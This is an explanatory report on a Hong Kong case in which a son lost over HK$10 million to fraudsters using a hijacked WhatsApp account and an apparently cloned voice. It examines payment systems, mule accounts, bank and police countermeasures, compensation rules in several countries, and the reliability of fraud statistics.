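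Hijackers can also fake an approval given in a chat. In the fake work group, they impersonated every other member, so if the company had asked a colleague to approve the transfer there, the hijackers could have written the approval themselves.

A useful rule would require the second person to phone whoever first requested the payment, using a number from the company's records. It should apply to the total sent over several days as well as to single transfers. The trading firm's employee sent HK$8 million in eight transfers, an average of HK$1 million each, so a HK$2 million limit per transfer might never have triggered a check.

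The son was paying from his own savings, and private customers do not normally need anyone else's approval. He could have made it a rule to tell a spouse, sibling or friend before sending more than a certain amount. Even someone who knew nothing about voice cloning could have asked whether he had phoned his father.

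## How the money moved, and what can stop or recover it

The son sent every payment himself. Most bank security exists to keep strangers out of a customer's account, so it had little chance of stopping him. Once the money had left, stopping it meant freezing it in the mule accounts, which received it for the fraudsters, before it was moved on. The police reached the son only after his savings had run out, and they have not reported recovering any of the money.

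### A transfer through the Faster Payment System

Only Frank on Fraud reports that the son used FPS, in seven transfers, but the system would have been an ordinary choice. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, introduced it in September 2018 and requires every licensed bank to take part. An HKMA article, *Implementation of a Faster payment System in Hong Kong*, and the regulator's user guide, *Faster Payment System (FPS)*, describe how a transfer works:

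1. The payer logs in to his bank and enters the amount and the recipient's mobile number, email address or account number.
2. His bank shows him the recipient's name with part of it masked, and he confirms the payment.
3. The bank checks that the instruction really comes from its customer, usually through its app on a phone he has registered.
4. FPS asks the recipient's bank whether the account can receive the money, unless it already knows, and then moves the sum from one bank's settlement account to the other's.
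5. Both banks receive a confirmation, and the recipient's bank credits the account. This takes seconds, at any hour of the day or night.

The name display catches typing errors and some impostors, such as a "company" whose account belongs to a private person. It was a poor safeguard here because the son thought he was paying a friend of his father's and would not have been surprised by an unfamiliar name. If the fraudsters had given the friend the account holder's name, the display would have made their story more believable.

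The HKMA's guide compares paying by FPS with paying in cash. FPS settles each payment between the banks individually and immediately, and the law makes that settlement final even if a bank later becomes insolvent. Banks put a similar rule in their contracts. Under Chong Hing Bank's customer terms (2019), a confirmed instruction is "final, irrevocable and binding".

Finality means that the son's bank cannot simply cancel a completed payment and take the money back, as it might with a cheque that has not cleared. It does not give the fraudsters a right to the money. The receiving bank can still block its customer's account, and a court can still order the account holder to repay.

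Seven FPS transfers would also have been unusually large, averaging more than HK$1.4 million each. Standard Chartered's *FPS Payments*, a guide for business customers, gives a limit of HK$1 million per transaction. The son's bank may have had a higher limit, the blog's count may be wrong, or the son may have sent some of the money through CHATS, an older system that HSBC also offers its business customers. CHATS settles payments in real time too, so using it would not have made the money easier to recover.

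### Why the bank's security checks did not stop him

Banks distinguish between unauthorised and authorised payments. In an unauthorised payment, a thief uses stolen login details or a stolen phone to send the customer's money. In an authorised payment, the customer sends the money himself, even if someone has lied to him about the reason. The son's transfers were authorised, so an identity check would have correctly confirmed who he was and let them through.

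Hong Kong has recently tightened such checks. In *New Anti-Digital Fraud Measures* (2025), the HKMA gave banks until the end of 2025 to start confirming logins and high-risk transactions through the customer's registered phone instead of a code sent by text message. Customers registering a new phone must pass facial recognition or a similarly strict test. These checks work well against intruders. Banks that introduced in-app confirmation for online card payments saw fraud rates fall by nearly 80 per cent, according to the HKMA (2025). But the son could pass the checks himself, using his own phone and face.

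The same rules call for a cooling-off period on some high-risk transactions, which would give a deceived customer time to think. But the HKMA applied it to payments that customers confirm by text message, because thieves can intercept the codes. A customer who confirms payments in the safer app may therefore get no delay.

Other measures limit what the real customer can do. Banks must let customers switch off the online functions for adding new payees and raising transfer limits. To restore either function, a customer must visit a branch or pass facial recognition. The HKMA also told banks to review their default transfer limits and set lower ones for unregistered payees.

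A low transfer limit would have helped the son only if he had left it in place. He evidently could send at least HK$1 million, either because his limit was already high or because he raised it. If he had needed to visit a branch first, he might have spoken to his father on the way, or a staff member might have asked about the payment, as one did in the case of the daughter's old voice notes.

A service called Money Safe would have been a stronger obstacle. It lets customers lock part of their savings and releases the money only after a face-to-face check. All retail banks in Hong Kong had to offer it by the end of 2025, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The son emptied his savings account, so locking most of the money beforehand would have forced him to stop early or go to the bank. He would have passed the identity check, but staff could also have asked what the money was for.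 The service suits savings that people rarely touch, but someone who moves large sums for a business might find it too inconvenient.

### What happens in a mule account

Fraudsters use mule accounts because a bank knows the name of every account holder. If the organisers received the money themselves, the first transfer would lead investigators to them. A mule lends, rents or sells his account and takes the risk of being traced for a fee. Hong Kong officials call mule accounts "stooge accounts".

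Suppose HK$1 million arrives in a mule account at 10:00. By 10:05 the person controlling it has sent HK$250,000 to each of four accounts at other banks. The fraudsters then split each of those sums among four more accounts, and by 10:10 sixteen accounts hold HK$62,500 each. From these accounts they can withdraw cash or buy cryptocurrency. The first bank sees a large sum arrive and leave at once, which looks suspicious, but the later banks see smaller payments and do not know the money came from a victim.

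One freeze could save the whole sum if the fraud is reported at 10:03, but by 10:10 investigators need to freeze sixteen accounts, possibly at sixteen banks. The police have not said what happened to the son's money after it reached the first accounts, but the fraudsters had at least the time between his first and last payments to move the earlier sums.

Hong Kong has many of these accounts. Police and banks counted 5,781 in the last quarter of 2025, down from 6,047 in the previous quarter, according to the Hong Kong Government's *HKPF holds 2026 Bank Staff Recognition Ceremony to commend banking industry* (2026). In a single case in June 2026, police arrested 69 suspects aged 18 to 60 over mule accounts used to launder HK$200 million, according to Yu's *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud* (2026).

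An account may also be in the name of someone who doesn't know it exists. One gang stole images of identity cards and used AI tools to replace the photographs with pictures of its own recruits, changing their hair and glasses to make them look like different applicants. It used the altered images to open bank and e-wallet accounts and laundered about HK$1.13 million, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社) in *警方全港性執法打擊詐騙等罪行 拘269人涉款3.2億* (2026). To counter such methods, the HKMA told banks in *Remote on-boarding of individual customers* (2026) to review how they open accounts online.

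That circular also recommends tiered limits, which start low and rise as a customer uses the account normally. Officials announced plans for such a limit in the spring, according to AASTOCKS's *1Q26 Elderly Investment Scam Losses Surge Nearly 70% YoY to HKD330 million*. They planned to stop people who had recently opened an account remotely from sending more than HK$100,000 a day to others, starting before the end of 2026.

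This seems a particularly good idea because it slows down the mule, not the victim. If the son had paid HK$1 million into a new account with that limit, its holder could have passed on only HK$100,000 by the end of the day, leaving HK$900,000 to freeze. Fraudsters could spread the money over ten new accounts, but they would have to recruit or invent ten holders. They could also buy older accounts, which the limit would not cover.

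### Scameter and the alerts that draw on it

The police's Scameter database is useful even to people who have never heard of it, because banks have checked the recipients of some transfers against it since November 2023. If the recipient's account is rated "High Risk", the bank warns the customer before he confirms the payment. At first the warnings covered FPS payments to a mobile number, email address or FPS identifier. In August 2024, 32 banks and ten e-wallet operators began extending them to internet banking and branches, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

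The Standard's *HK expands anti fraud alert system to include ATM transactions* describes the alert system's next extension, to cash machines. Raymond Siu, then police chief, said the machines would have the warnings by the end of March 2025, Ma reported in *Hong Kong ATMs to have pop-up warnings as scam losses mount*. The HKMA later required banks to keep an alert on the screen for at least ten seconds so that customers could not dismiss it before reading it.

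Banks had issued over 655,000 alerts by the end of June 2024, about 3,000 a day. Siu later gave a total of about 715,000. The Standard reported only 24,000 for the third quarter of 2024, or about 260 a day. The two sets of figures may count different kinds of transaction, but the pace also seems to have dropped sharply after June, since Siu's total is only about 60,000 higher than the June figure. None of these reports gives the number of customers who cancelled a payment after seeing an alert, which would show how well the warnings work.

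A new mule account triggers no alert because no one has reported it yet. Suppose fraudsters start using an account on Tuesday morning and abandon it that evening. The first victim becomes suspicious on Wednesday and calls the police, who add the account to Scameter. Anyone who then tries to pay into it will see a warning, but the fraudsters have already moved to another account. Scameter is also open to the public, so fraudsters can look up their own accounts and drop any that the police have flagged.

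Other victims might already have reported the accounts the son paid into, but the police have not said whether his bank showed him an alert. If it did not, the lack of an alert may have reassured him, although it would have meant only that the accounts were not yet in the database. The police warning in August, reported by RTHK, gives more useful advice, which is to treat any request to pay an unfamiliar third party or e-wallet as a warning sign.

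Banks can reduce the delay by looking for accounts connected to those already on the list, such as accounts that share a phone number or email address. The HKMA now expects banks to search for these links and report what they find to the police, according to the law firm Timothy Loh LLP. The HKMA and the police also planned to test a model that combines account-opening data from different banks. According to AASTOCKS, it might catch, for example, a person who opens several accounts online in the early hours. One bank might see nothing odd in a single application. A careful mule who opens one account and waits a few months would still be hard to spot.

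### Information sharing between banks

A bank that closed a suspicious account used to have little way to warn the bank that had received the money. The police and banks set up the Financial Intelligence Evaluation Sharing Tool (FINEST) in June 2023. At first, ten banks used it, and it carried information only about companies' accounts, although most people who lend an account lend a personal one.

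A change to the banking law, in force since 3 November 2025, lets banks share information about individuals when they suspect money laundering or similar crimes. The upgraded platform opened on 15 December, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, said in Now Finance's (Now財經台) *【金管局加強防騙】余偉文:從4方面打擊詐騙* that all 28 retail banks had joined by the end of June 2026 and were sharing about 760 cases a month. All the retail banks were therefore on the platform a month before the police disclosed the son's loss.

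Sharing is still voluntary, and a bank can share information only once it suspects something. The example with sixteen accounts also shows how little time a bank has to act. An alert that reaches the second bank after an hour may help convict a mule, but the money will probably be gone by then. Yue did not say how quickly banks respond to each other.

### How the police find victims who have not complained

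The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre is the police unit that works with banks to stop payments. Since May 2023, it has also run a scheme called Upstream Scam Intervention to reach people who do not yet know that they are victims. Officers study a mule account's transactions, contact people who seem to have paid into it because of a scam, and try to persuade them not to send more.

The police have published little about the patterns they look for. An obvious one would be an account that receives large sums from unconnected people and empties soon afterwards. This method can find victims whom ordinary alerts miss, because one lead to an account lets officers find everyone else who has paid into it. It cannot help the first victim of a new account before he pays.

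In 2025 the scheme stopped 4,060 frauds in progress and prevented losses of over HK$480 million, or about HK$118,000 per case. It prevented about HK$294 million more than in 2024, which accounts for 29 per cent of the HK$1.03 billion fall in fraud losses in 2025. The centre credits the scheme with nearly half of the fall, which is too high because the scheme had already saved about HK$186 million in 2024. Even the 29 per cent is reliable only if the police know how much each victim would otherwise have sent.

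Officers may well have found the son through this scheme. The Hong Kong China News Agency reported that they contacted him on their own initiative, as the police say they do under the scheme. But no report on his case names the scheme, and the police may have learned of the fraud another way. If they did find him through it, they reached him too late. The published totals count only successful interventions, so they leave out people who had no money left to protect when the police called.

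Fraudsters also impersonate the police, so a person who gets such a call has to decide whether the caller is really an officer. He can hang up and dial 18222, the police Anti-Scam Helpline. An officer trying to prevent a fraud has no reason to object or to ask him to move his money.

### Getting the money back

A victim should call the 18222 helpline and his bank as soon as he realises what has happened. The helpline and a separate line for banks enabled police to intercept HK$2.09 billion in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024. The average was about HK$1.35 million across 1,552 cases, so police can evidently stop very large sums when they are told in time.

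The same announcement says that 13.1 per cent of "all such cases" were intercepted. That phrase cannot mean all frauds, because the 1,552 intercepted cases are under 4 per cent of the 43,212 frauds that police recorded that year. It may refer to cases in which someone asked for a payment to be stopped. The share intercepted appears higher by value, but dividing the intercepted money by the total losses of HK$8.1 billion would be misleading, because the intercepted money may include sums that foreign victims sent to Hong Kong accounts.

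The first step in recovering stolen money is to freeze it. Under Hong Kong's money-laundering law, a bank that suspects an account contains criminal proceeds must report it to the police, and risks committing an offence if it then pays the money out without their consent. The police can therefore freeze an account in practice by withholding consent, without first going to court. Hong Kong's highest court upheld this practice in 2024.

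The victim may still need a court order to get the money. The Hong Kong Government's *Assisting victims of telecommunications and online fraud cases in claiming compensation* explains that the choice of court depends on the amount claimed. A claim for HK$10 million would go to the High Court. He would usually sue the account holders, whose names the banks know. If ten victims paid into an account that has HK$300,000 left, they may have to share that sum. A mule who has already passed on the rest may be unable to repay it.

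The legislator who prompted that government statement had asked for a simpler and cheaper way to recover money. The government replied by listing the existing courts and saying that most were meeting their targets for waiting times, which does not really answer the complaint about cost.

### The criminal law

The fraudsters would face long sentences if the police caught them. The maximum penalties appear in the Hong Kong Government's *Stepping up efforts to combat fraud*:

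| Offence | Maximum penalty | Who might have committed it here |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 14 years in prison | The people who posed as the father |
| Obtaining property by deception | 10 years in prison | The people who posed as the father |
| Dealing with the proceeds of a serious crime | 14 years in prison and a HK$5 million fine | The account holders and anyone else who moved the money |

Hong Kong has no separate offence of selling or renting out a bank account, unlike Singapore and mainland China. Prosecutors use the third offence in the table, which requires them to prove that the holder knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the money came from crime. A student who gave a stranger his banking password for a weekly fee might say he thought the arrangement was for tax purposes. Courts do not have to believe him, but a specific offence would make such cases simpler. The government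 said in October 2025 that it would keep using the existing law and review it if necessary.

Since the end of 2023 the police have asked courts to give account holders longer sentences because the crime is common. By the end of August 2025 judges had lengthened the sentences of 169 holders by between 10 and just over 30 per cent, and those holders received between 21 and 75 months. In 2024 alone police arrested about 7,700 people for selling their accounts or letting others use them to launder money, according to a joint announcement with the HKMA.

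The people arrested are the easiest to find because their names are in the banks' records. Bank account holders made up about 70 per cent of the 4,906 people arrested for fraud and money laundering in the first eight months of 2025. The people who hijack WhatsApp accounts and write the messages can work from anywhere and replace a mule within days.

When a scam's organisers are abroad, the obstacles to prosecuting them are more practical than legal. Hong Kong courts can try a fraud if an important part of it took place in the city, and the son's money apparently went to accounts there. But investigators have to identify the organisers from foreign phone and internet records, persuade another country's police to arrest them, then either bring them to Hong Kong or leave the prosecution to that country, and the fraudsters have more time to move at each stage.

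Cooperation between police forces does lead to arrests. In June 2026, police from Hong Kong and the mainland arrested 15 people when they broke up a phishing gang that had impersonated government services (Lam, 2026, *Hong Kong, mainland police smash HK$16.8 million cross-border phishing syndicate*). FRONTIER+, a network of police forces that Hong Kong helped to found in October 2024, made 1,858 arrests in its first joint operation, in cases involving losses of over HK$1.5 billion. The forces froze more than 32,000 bank accounts, but most of the money had already moved, and they intercepted only about HK$160 million, roughly a tenth of the losses.

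### Who bears the loss

In Hong Kong, the son bears the loss unless the police recover the money or he wins a claim against someone. Bank customers generally do not have to pay for unauthorised transactions unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, but no scheme reimburses payments they made themselves. A claim against his own bank would be difficult. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out its customer's clear instruction and has no duty to question whether the payment is wise. The ruling does not bind Hong Kong courts, but they give English banking decisions considerable weight.

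Since October 2024, the United Kingdom's Payment Systems Regulator has required payment companies to reimburse consumers who were tricked into sending money to another UK account. The sending and receiving companies each pay half. They can refuse a claim if they prove that the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. The rules initially capped reimbursement at £85,000 per claim, and a company may deduct up to £100.

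Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers a narrower group. It applies when someone gives away login details on a fake website and a scammer then uses them to make a payment. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending an alert, it bears the whole loss. If only the phone company failed in its duties, the phone company pays. The framework excludes payments that the victim authorised. *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from MAS, the country's central bank, answers a member of parliament's question that likewise concerned "unauthorised digital transactions" that take place within seconds.

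Singapore does more to stop authorised payments than to refund them. Since July 2025, a law has let the police order banks to restrict the account of someone who insists on paying a scammer. But the police would first have to know about the payments, and they would not have needed an order to stop the son, who seems to have accepted that he had been deceived once officers told him.

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams once the government has designated their sector. A victim can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties, including for a payment he authorised, but he has no automatic right to a refund. The government planned to introduce the detailed rules in stages.

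| Place | Covers a payment the victim authorised? | Limit | Likely result for a loss of HK$10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | No | No scheme | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | Yes, between UK accounts | £85,000 per claim | About HK$900,000, or 9 per cent |
| Singapore | No | None for losses it covers | Nothing |
| Australia | Yes, if a company broke its duties | Depends on where the victim claims | Uncertain, possibly only through a court |

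The British figure applies if all the payments formed one claim against one bank and the son was paying as a consumer. The outcome in Australia is less clear. The financial ombudsman there could usually award no more than A$631,500 in 2026 and could not hear claims above A$1,263,000. HK$10 million is well over both limits, so the son might have had to reduce his claim or sue. He would also have had to show what the bank or WhatsApp did wrong.

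#### Should banks or platforms pay?

The Hong Kong government opposed compulsory compensation in June 2026. It argued that liability is hard to determine, that refunds might make people less careful, and that compulsory compensation could interfere with normal business. It also said that investigations might take a long time and that a company that had met its obligations would not have to pay. The government added that such schemes are uncommon and that no concrete figures show they work.

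The concern about carelessness is reasonable for small payments, since a person who expects a full refund may not bother to call before sending HK$5,000. It is much weaker for a loss as large as the son's. Under the British cap he would still have lost more than HK$9 million, and nobody would risk that much just because a bank might return the rest. Companies have a better objection to unlimited refunds, which is that two dishonest people could stage a fraud and split the money.

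The best argument for making banks pay for scam losses is that they can see signs of fraud that a customer can't. The son saw one plausible request at a time, while his bank could see him emptying his savings into several unfamiliar accounts, and the receiving banks could see whether the money left at once. A bank that shares the losses has a financial reason to act on those signs. Splitting the losses with the receiving bank also gives it a reason to close mule accounts, which otherwise cost it little.

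However, a cap weakens that incentive for the largest frauds. A British bank that lets through HK$10 million owes the victim no more than one that lets through HK$900,000. Regulators may therefore need to combine refunds with a power to pause payments and ask questions. British banks can now delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while they investigate, according to HM Treasury's *Banks* (2026). Three days would have given the son plenty of time to talk to his father. Such delays would also hold up honest customers whose urgent payments looked strange, so banks would have to use the power sparingly.

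Hong Kong banks already do some of this voluntarily. They detected 2,686 scam cases in the first nine months of 2025, according to The Standard's *Banks detect 2686 scam cases in first nine months*. Frontline staff also prevented 595 cases over the whole year by helping customers who seemed to be in trouble. But a customer using an app at night may never speak to staff, and a voluntary system does not compensate him if the bank misses the signs.

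Making only banks pay would also leave out the companies whose services the fraudsters used first. The hijackers needed the father's WhatsApp account before they could ask for anything, and many hijackings begin with a text message on a phone network. The third version of the Anti-Scam Consumer Protection Charter, Hong Kong's main agreement with these companies on financial scams, commits them to handle reports, vet advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements. None of these measures would have prevented a stranger's device from accessing the father's account. The commitments are also voluntary, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Anti-Scam Consumer Protection Charter*.

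Deciding how much WhatsApp should pay in a case like this would be hard, because the father may have approved the hijackers' device despite a clear warning, or he may have seen no warning at all. Australia at least applies the relevant test, which is whether the company took reasonable steps. But a victim cannot easily establish that, because the company holds the records. Under a fairer rule, the victim would first show that someone hijacked the account, and the platform would then have to show what steps it had taken.

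## How common WhatsApp hijacking and cloned-voice fraud are

Hong Kong police recorded 1,993 WhatsApp hijackings in the first seven months of 2026, or about 285 a month. That is twice the monthly rate of 2025 but less than half the rate during the wave of late 2023. Nobody knows how many of the hijackers used a cloned voice. The police recorded no deepfake-related scams from January to May 2026, but victims who don't suspect that AI was used will not report its use.

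### Reported hijackings since 2023

The police have released figures for different periods and different sets of apps. The South China Morning Post reported the figures for 2023 and early 2024, The Standard those for all of 2025, and RTHK those for 2026. In the table, "about" marks numbers calculated from the percentage changes in these reports. For example, cases fell by 34.5 per cent to 1,669 in 2025, so there were about 2,550 in 2024 (1,669/0.655).

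| Period | Apps | Cases | Cases per month | Losses (HK$) | Mean loss (HK$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2023 | All messaging apps | 3,137 | 627 | Over 65 million | 21,000 |
| January–March 2024 | All messaging apps | 864 | 288 | 20.4 million | 24,000 |
| 2024 | WhatsApp | About 2,550 | 212 | 73 million | 29,000 |
| 2025 | WhatsApp | 1,669 | 139 | 240 million | 144,000 |
| January–July 2025 | WhatsApp | About 740 | 105 | About 189 million | 256,000 |
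| August–December 2025 | WhatsApp | About 930 | 186 | About 51 million | 55,000 |
| January–July 2026 | WhatsApp | 1,993 | 285 | 146.3 million | 73,000 |

The first two rows include other apps, but WhatsApp accounted for over 90 per cent of cases in early 2024, so including them makes little difference. Monthly cases had dropped to double digits by the end of 2023, so some earlier months must have been well above the 2023 average of 627.

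Another count for 2026, of 2,020 cases and HK$150 million in losses, covers all instant messaging apps. The Standard puts WhatsApp's share at 99 per cent, which matches 1,993 of the 2,020 cases. Cases rose by 154 per cent across all apps and 170 per cent on WhatsApp, which implies that hijackings on other apps fell from about 57 to 27 while those on WhatsApp nearly tripled.

WhatsApp hijackings probably became more frequent during 2026. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a government paper for legislators, lists 1,250 cases of unauthorised access to online accounts from January to May. If the police count all WhatsApp hijackings in that category, there were at most an average of 250 a month in that period and at least 743 in June and July, or over 370 a month.

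But technology crime as a whole fell. The same paper reports 11,565 cases from January to May, 13.9 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Unauthorised access to accounts made up 11 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent in 2025. *首九月逾兩萬宗科技罪案 損失38億* (陳, 2026) reports just over 20,000 technology crimes and losses of about HK$3.8 billion for the first nine months, down by nearly 12 and 15 per cent respectively.

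WhatsApp hijacking is still a small part of Hong Kong's fraud losses. Investment fraud cost victims HK$1.66 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港上半年錄逾2萬宗騙案損失35億港元* (2026). That is 11 times what hijackings cost in seven months.

All these figures are counts of reports to the police. Someone who recovers his account before anyone pays may never report it, and a publicity campaign can raise the number of reports even if the amount of crime stays the same. It is also unclear how the police count a case with two victims, such as a father who loses his account and a son who loses his money.

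### Why the average loss misleads

The mean loss per case roughly halved, from HK$144,000 in 2025 to HK$73,000 in the first seven months of 2026. A few very large losses pull these means up, so neither describes a typical victim's loss. Most victims lost tens of thousands of dollars at most, according to the police. For example, if nine people lose HK$20,000 each and a tenth loses HK$1 million, the mean is HK$118,000, but the median, the loss of the person in the middle, is HK$20,000. The reports on these police figures do not give a median.

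One case may account for the apparent fall. The merchant who lost about HK$145 million in a deal for mining equipment was probably the victim of a WhatsApp hijacking. If the police included him in the 2025 total, his loss must be in the January to July figures, because victims lost only about HK$51 million in the rest of the year. Without him, the mean loss for those seven months drops from HK$256,000 to about HK$60,000. That is close to the HK$55,000 for August to December, so the police probably did include him.

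On that assumption, the 22.7 per cent fall in losses that RTHK reported between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026 becomes a rise if the merchant is left out. Losses then more than tripled, from about HK$44 million to HK$146.3 million, and the mean loss rose slightly. The police were right to warn people not to take the lower total as a sign of better security.

The son's loss similarly raised the average for a shorter period. In the two weeks to 29 July 2026, more than 150 hijackings cost victims over HK$26 million, a mean of about HK$173,000. The son lost over HK$10 million, about 38 per cent of the total. Without his case, the mean falls to about HK$107,000.

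Police gave similar counts for two other fortnights:

| Two weeks | Cases | Losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 June 2026 | Over 150 | Over HK$20 million | HK$133,000 |
| To 29 July 2026 | Over 150 | Over HK$26 million | HK$173,000 |
| To mid-October 2026 | Over 150 | Over HK$15 million | HK$100,000 |

The June figures come from the Hong Kong Commercial Daily's *警方2周接逾150宗WhatsApp賬戶騎劫案 損失逾2000萬元* (2026) and the October ones from Sing Tao. "Over 150" is a minimum, so these counts cannot show whether cases rose or fell between June and October.

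All three means are well above the January to July mean of HK$73,000. The police may tend to publish a two-week count when a large loss makes it newsworthy, in which case these fortnights are not typical. The October count included the virtual-currency company that lost over HK$4 million. Without that case, the mean is about HK$74,000, almost the same as for January to July.

Recent figures from Singapore give some idea of losses without such cases. At least 128 people there lost a total of at least S$249,000 to hijacked WhatsApp accounts between the start of September and 21 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Scammers posing as friends and family hijack WhatsApp accounts to seek loans* (2026). The mean loss was about S$1,900 (roughly HK$12,000), which fits what Hong Kong police say about most victims.

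### Official counts of cloned-voice fraud

The count of zero deepfake-related cases for January to May 2026 comes from the same paper for legislators, which the government submitted for a meeting on 13 July, about two weeks before the police disclosed the son's case. In the paper, the government does not define "deepfake-related" or state how much evidence the police need to record a case as one. The police suspected AI in the son's case by the end of August, but it is not known whether they have added it to the count.

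Earlier numbers were also very small. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reported in June 2024 that police knew of three cases since the beginning of 2023. In one, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans online, so its targets were finance companies rather than anyone's relatives.

For some other crimes, the police do not count AI use. In July 2026 the Hong Kong Government replied to a question about blackmail with AI-generated material, in *LCQ11*, that the police keep no separate figures on it because AI is a tool and not a category of crime. That is reasonable as a matter of law, since blackmail is the same offence however the criminal made the picture, but it means nobody can work out from the crime statistics how often blackmailers used AI.

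Singapore does not keep a count either. A legislator asked how many reports there had been of deepfakes impersonating public figures, businesses or government agencies. The minister answered that the police do not track this because identifying AI-generated content usually takes a more detailed forensic examination (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures*, 2026). Investigators tracing stolen money also may not need to know how the criminals made a voice.

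The most detailed official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the yearly summary from its Internet Crime Complaint Center. This edition is the first with a section on AI. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 22,364 of the report's 1,008,597 complaints (2.2 per cent) referred to AI, and they involved US$893 million of the US$20.877 billion in reported losses (4.3 per cent).

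Very little of this money went to people imitating relatives. Investment scams accounted for US$632 million, about 71 per cent of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a family member in trouble, cost a little over US$5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. The son lost US$1.27 million, about a quarter of that amount, but his case might not have counted as a distress scam because the supposed father was not in trouble.

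The FBI's figures also depend on how it identified AI use. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the 22,000 complaints as ones that "reported AI-related information", which suggests that the FBI sorted complaints by what people wrote in them and did not test recordings. Some of the complaints might concern fake investments in AI companies, where the criminals used no AI. SecureWorld, however, writes of losses with a "confirmed AI nexus", which sounds as though investigators had checked. The FBI warns that its figures may be too low, but for particular kinds of fraud they could also be too high.

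### How victims' reports go wrong

A count based on victims' reports can miss most cloned voices and still come out too high. Suppose $N$ frauds involve a voice, and criminals cloned it in a share $q$ of them. If a share $s$ of the victims of clones report AI, and a share $f$ of the other victims do so by mistake, then

$$\text{reports of AI} = N\,[\,q s + (1-q) f\,]$$

In the experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called 42 per cent of cloned voices and 38 per cent of real voices artificial. If 100 of 1,000 voice frauds used a clone, and victims judged voices at the same rates, they would report AI in 42 of the cloned cases and 342 of the other 900. The total of 384 would be nearly four times the true number, but would still miss 58 of the 100 cloned cases.

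Now suppose most victims never think about how the criminals produced the voice. If 20 per cent of the 100 victims of clones mention AI, and 2 per cent of the 900 other victims do, the police would count 38 cases of cloning instead of 100, and 18 of the 38 would be mistaken.

Unlike people in a listening test, fraud victims know afterwards that they were deceived, but they still may not know how. The parent who received the daughter's old voice notes could easily have reported a cloned voice if nobody had worked out what happened.

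News coverage can change the answers too. A person who has read about voice cloning is more likely to blame it for a convincing voice, so $f$ may rise after a well-known case. Reports of AI would then increase even if criminals used it no more often. Better public knowledge also raises $s$, which makes the count more complete, so a reader cannot tell from the total alone whether false reports rose or more real cases were counted.

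### Why company surveys are weak evidence

Companies that sell fraud protection often publish alarming survey figures about AI. They have a commercial reason to choose questions that produce large numbers, but the results would be unreliable even without one, because respondents have to judge for themselves whether a voice was cloned. When an event is rare, a few mistaken answers can outnumber the real cases.

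If one person in 1,000 has lost money to a cloned voice, a survey of 1,000 people should include about one victim. But if 2 per cent of the others misread the question or wrongly blame AI, about 21 people would report being victims, 21 times the true number. A larger sample would not help, because the number of mistaken answers would grow in proportion.

Some surveys do not measure fraud. McAfee's 44 per cent, for instance, is the share of people who expected to reply to a message rather than those who had lost money.

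Growth rates are also easy to misread. In the Hong Kong Government's June 2024 *LCQ9*, a legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong within a year. The police knew of three cases in about a year and a half. Both could be correct if the study counted attempts to pass online identity checks, most of which fail and never reach the police. A tenfold rise could also be an increase from two cases to 20, so readers need the underlying numbers to judge how common the scams are.

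A better estimate would start with a random sample of reported hijackings. Officers would ask every victim in it whether he had received a voice note, keep the audio, and have an examiner compare it with genuine recordings. If the examiner found no clone in 100 cases, the police could be fairly confident that the true share was below about 3 per cent, because

$$(1-0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

If 3 per cent of all cases involved a clone, a sample of 100 would have only about a 1-in-20 chance of containing none. Three per cent of the 1,993 cases from January to July 2026 would be about 60. The estimate would be too low if the examiner missed convincing clones, so the police would first have to test the method on recordings of known origin. They may eventually have better tools, since they began researching anti-deepfake technology in May 2026 with Cyberport, the city's government-backed technology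 park.
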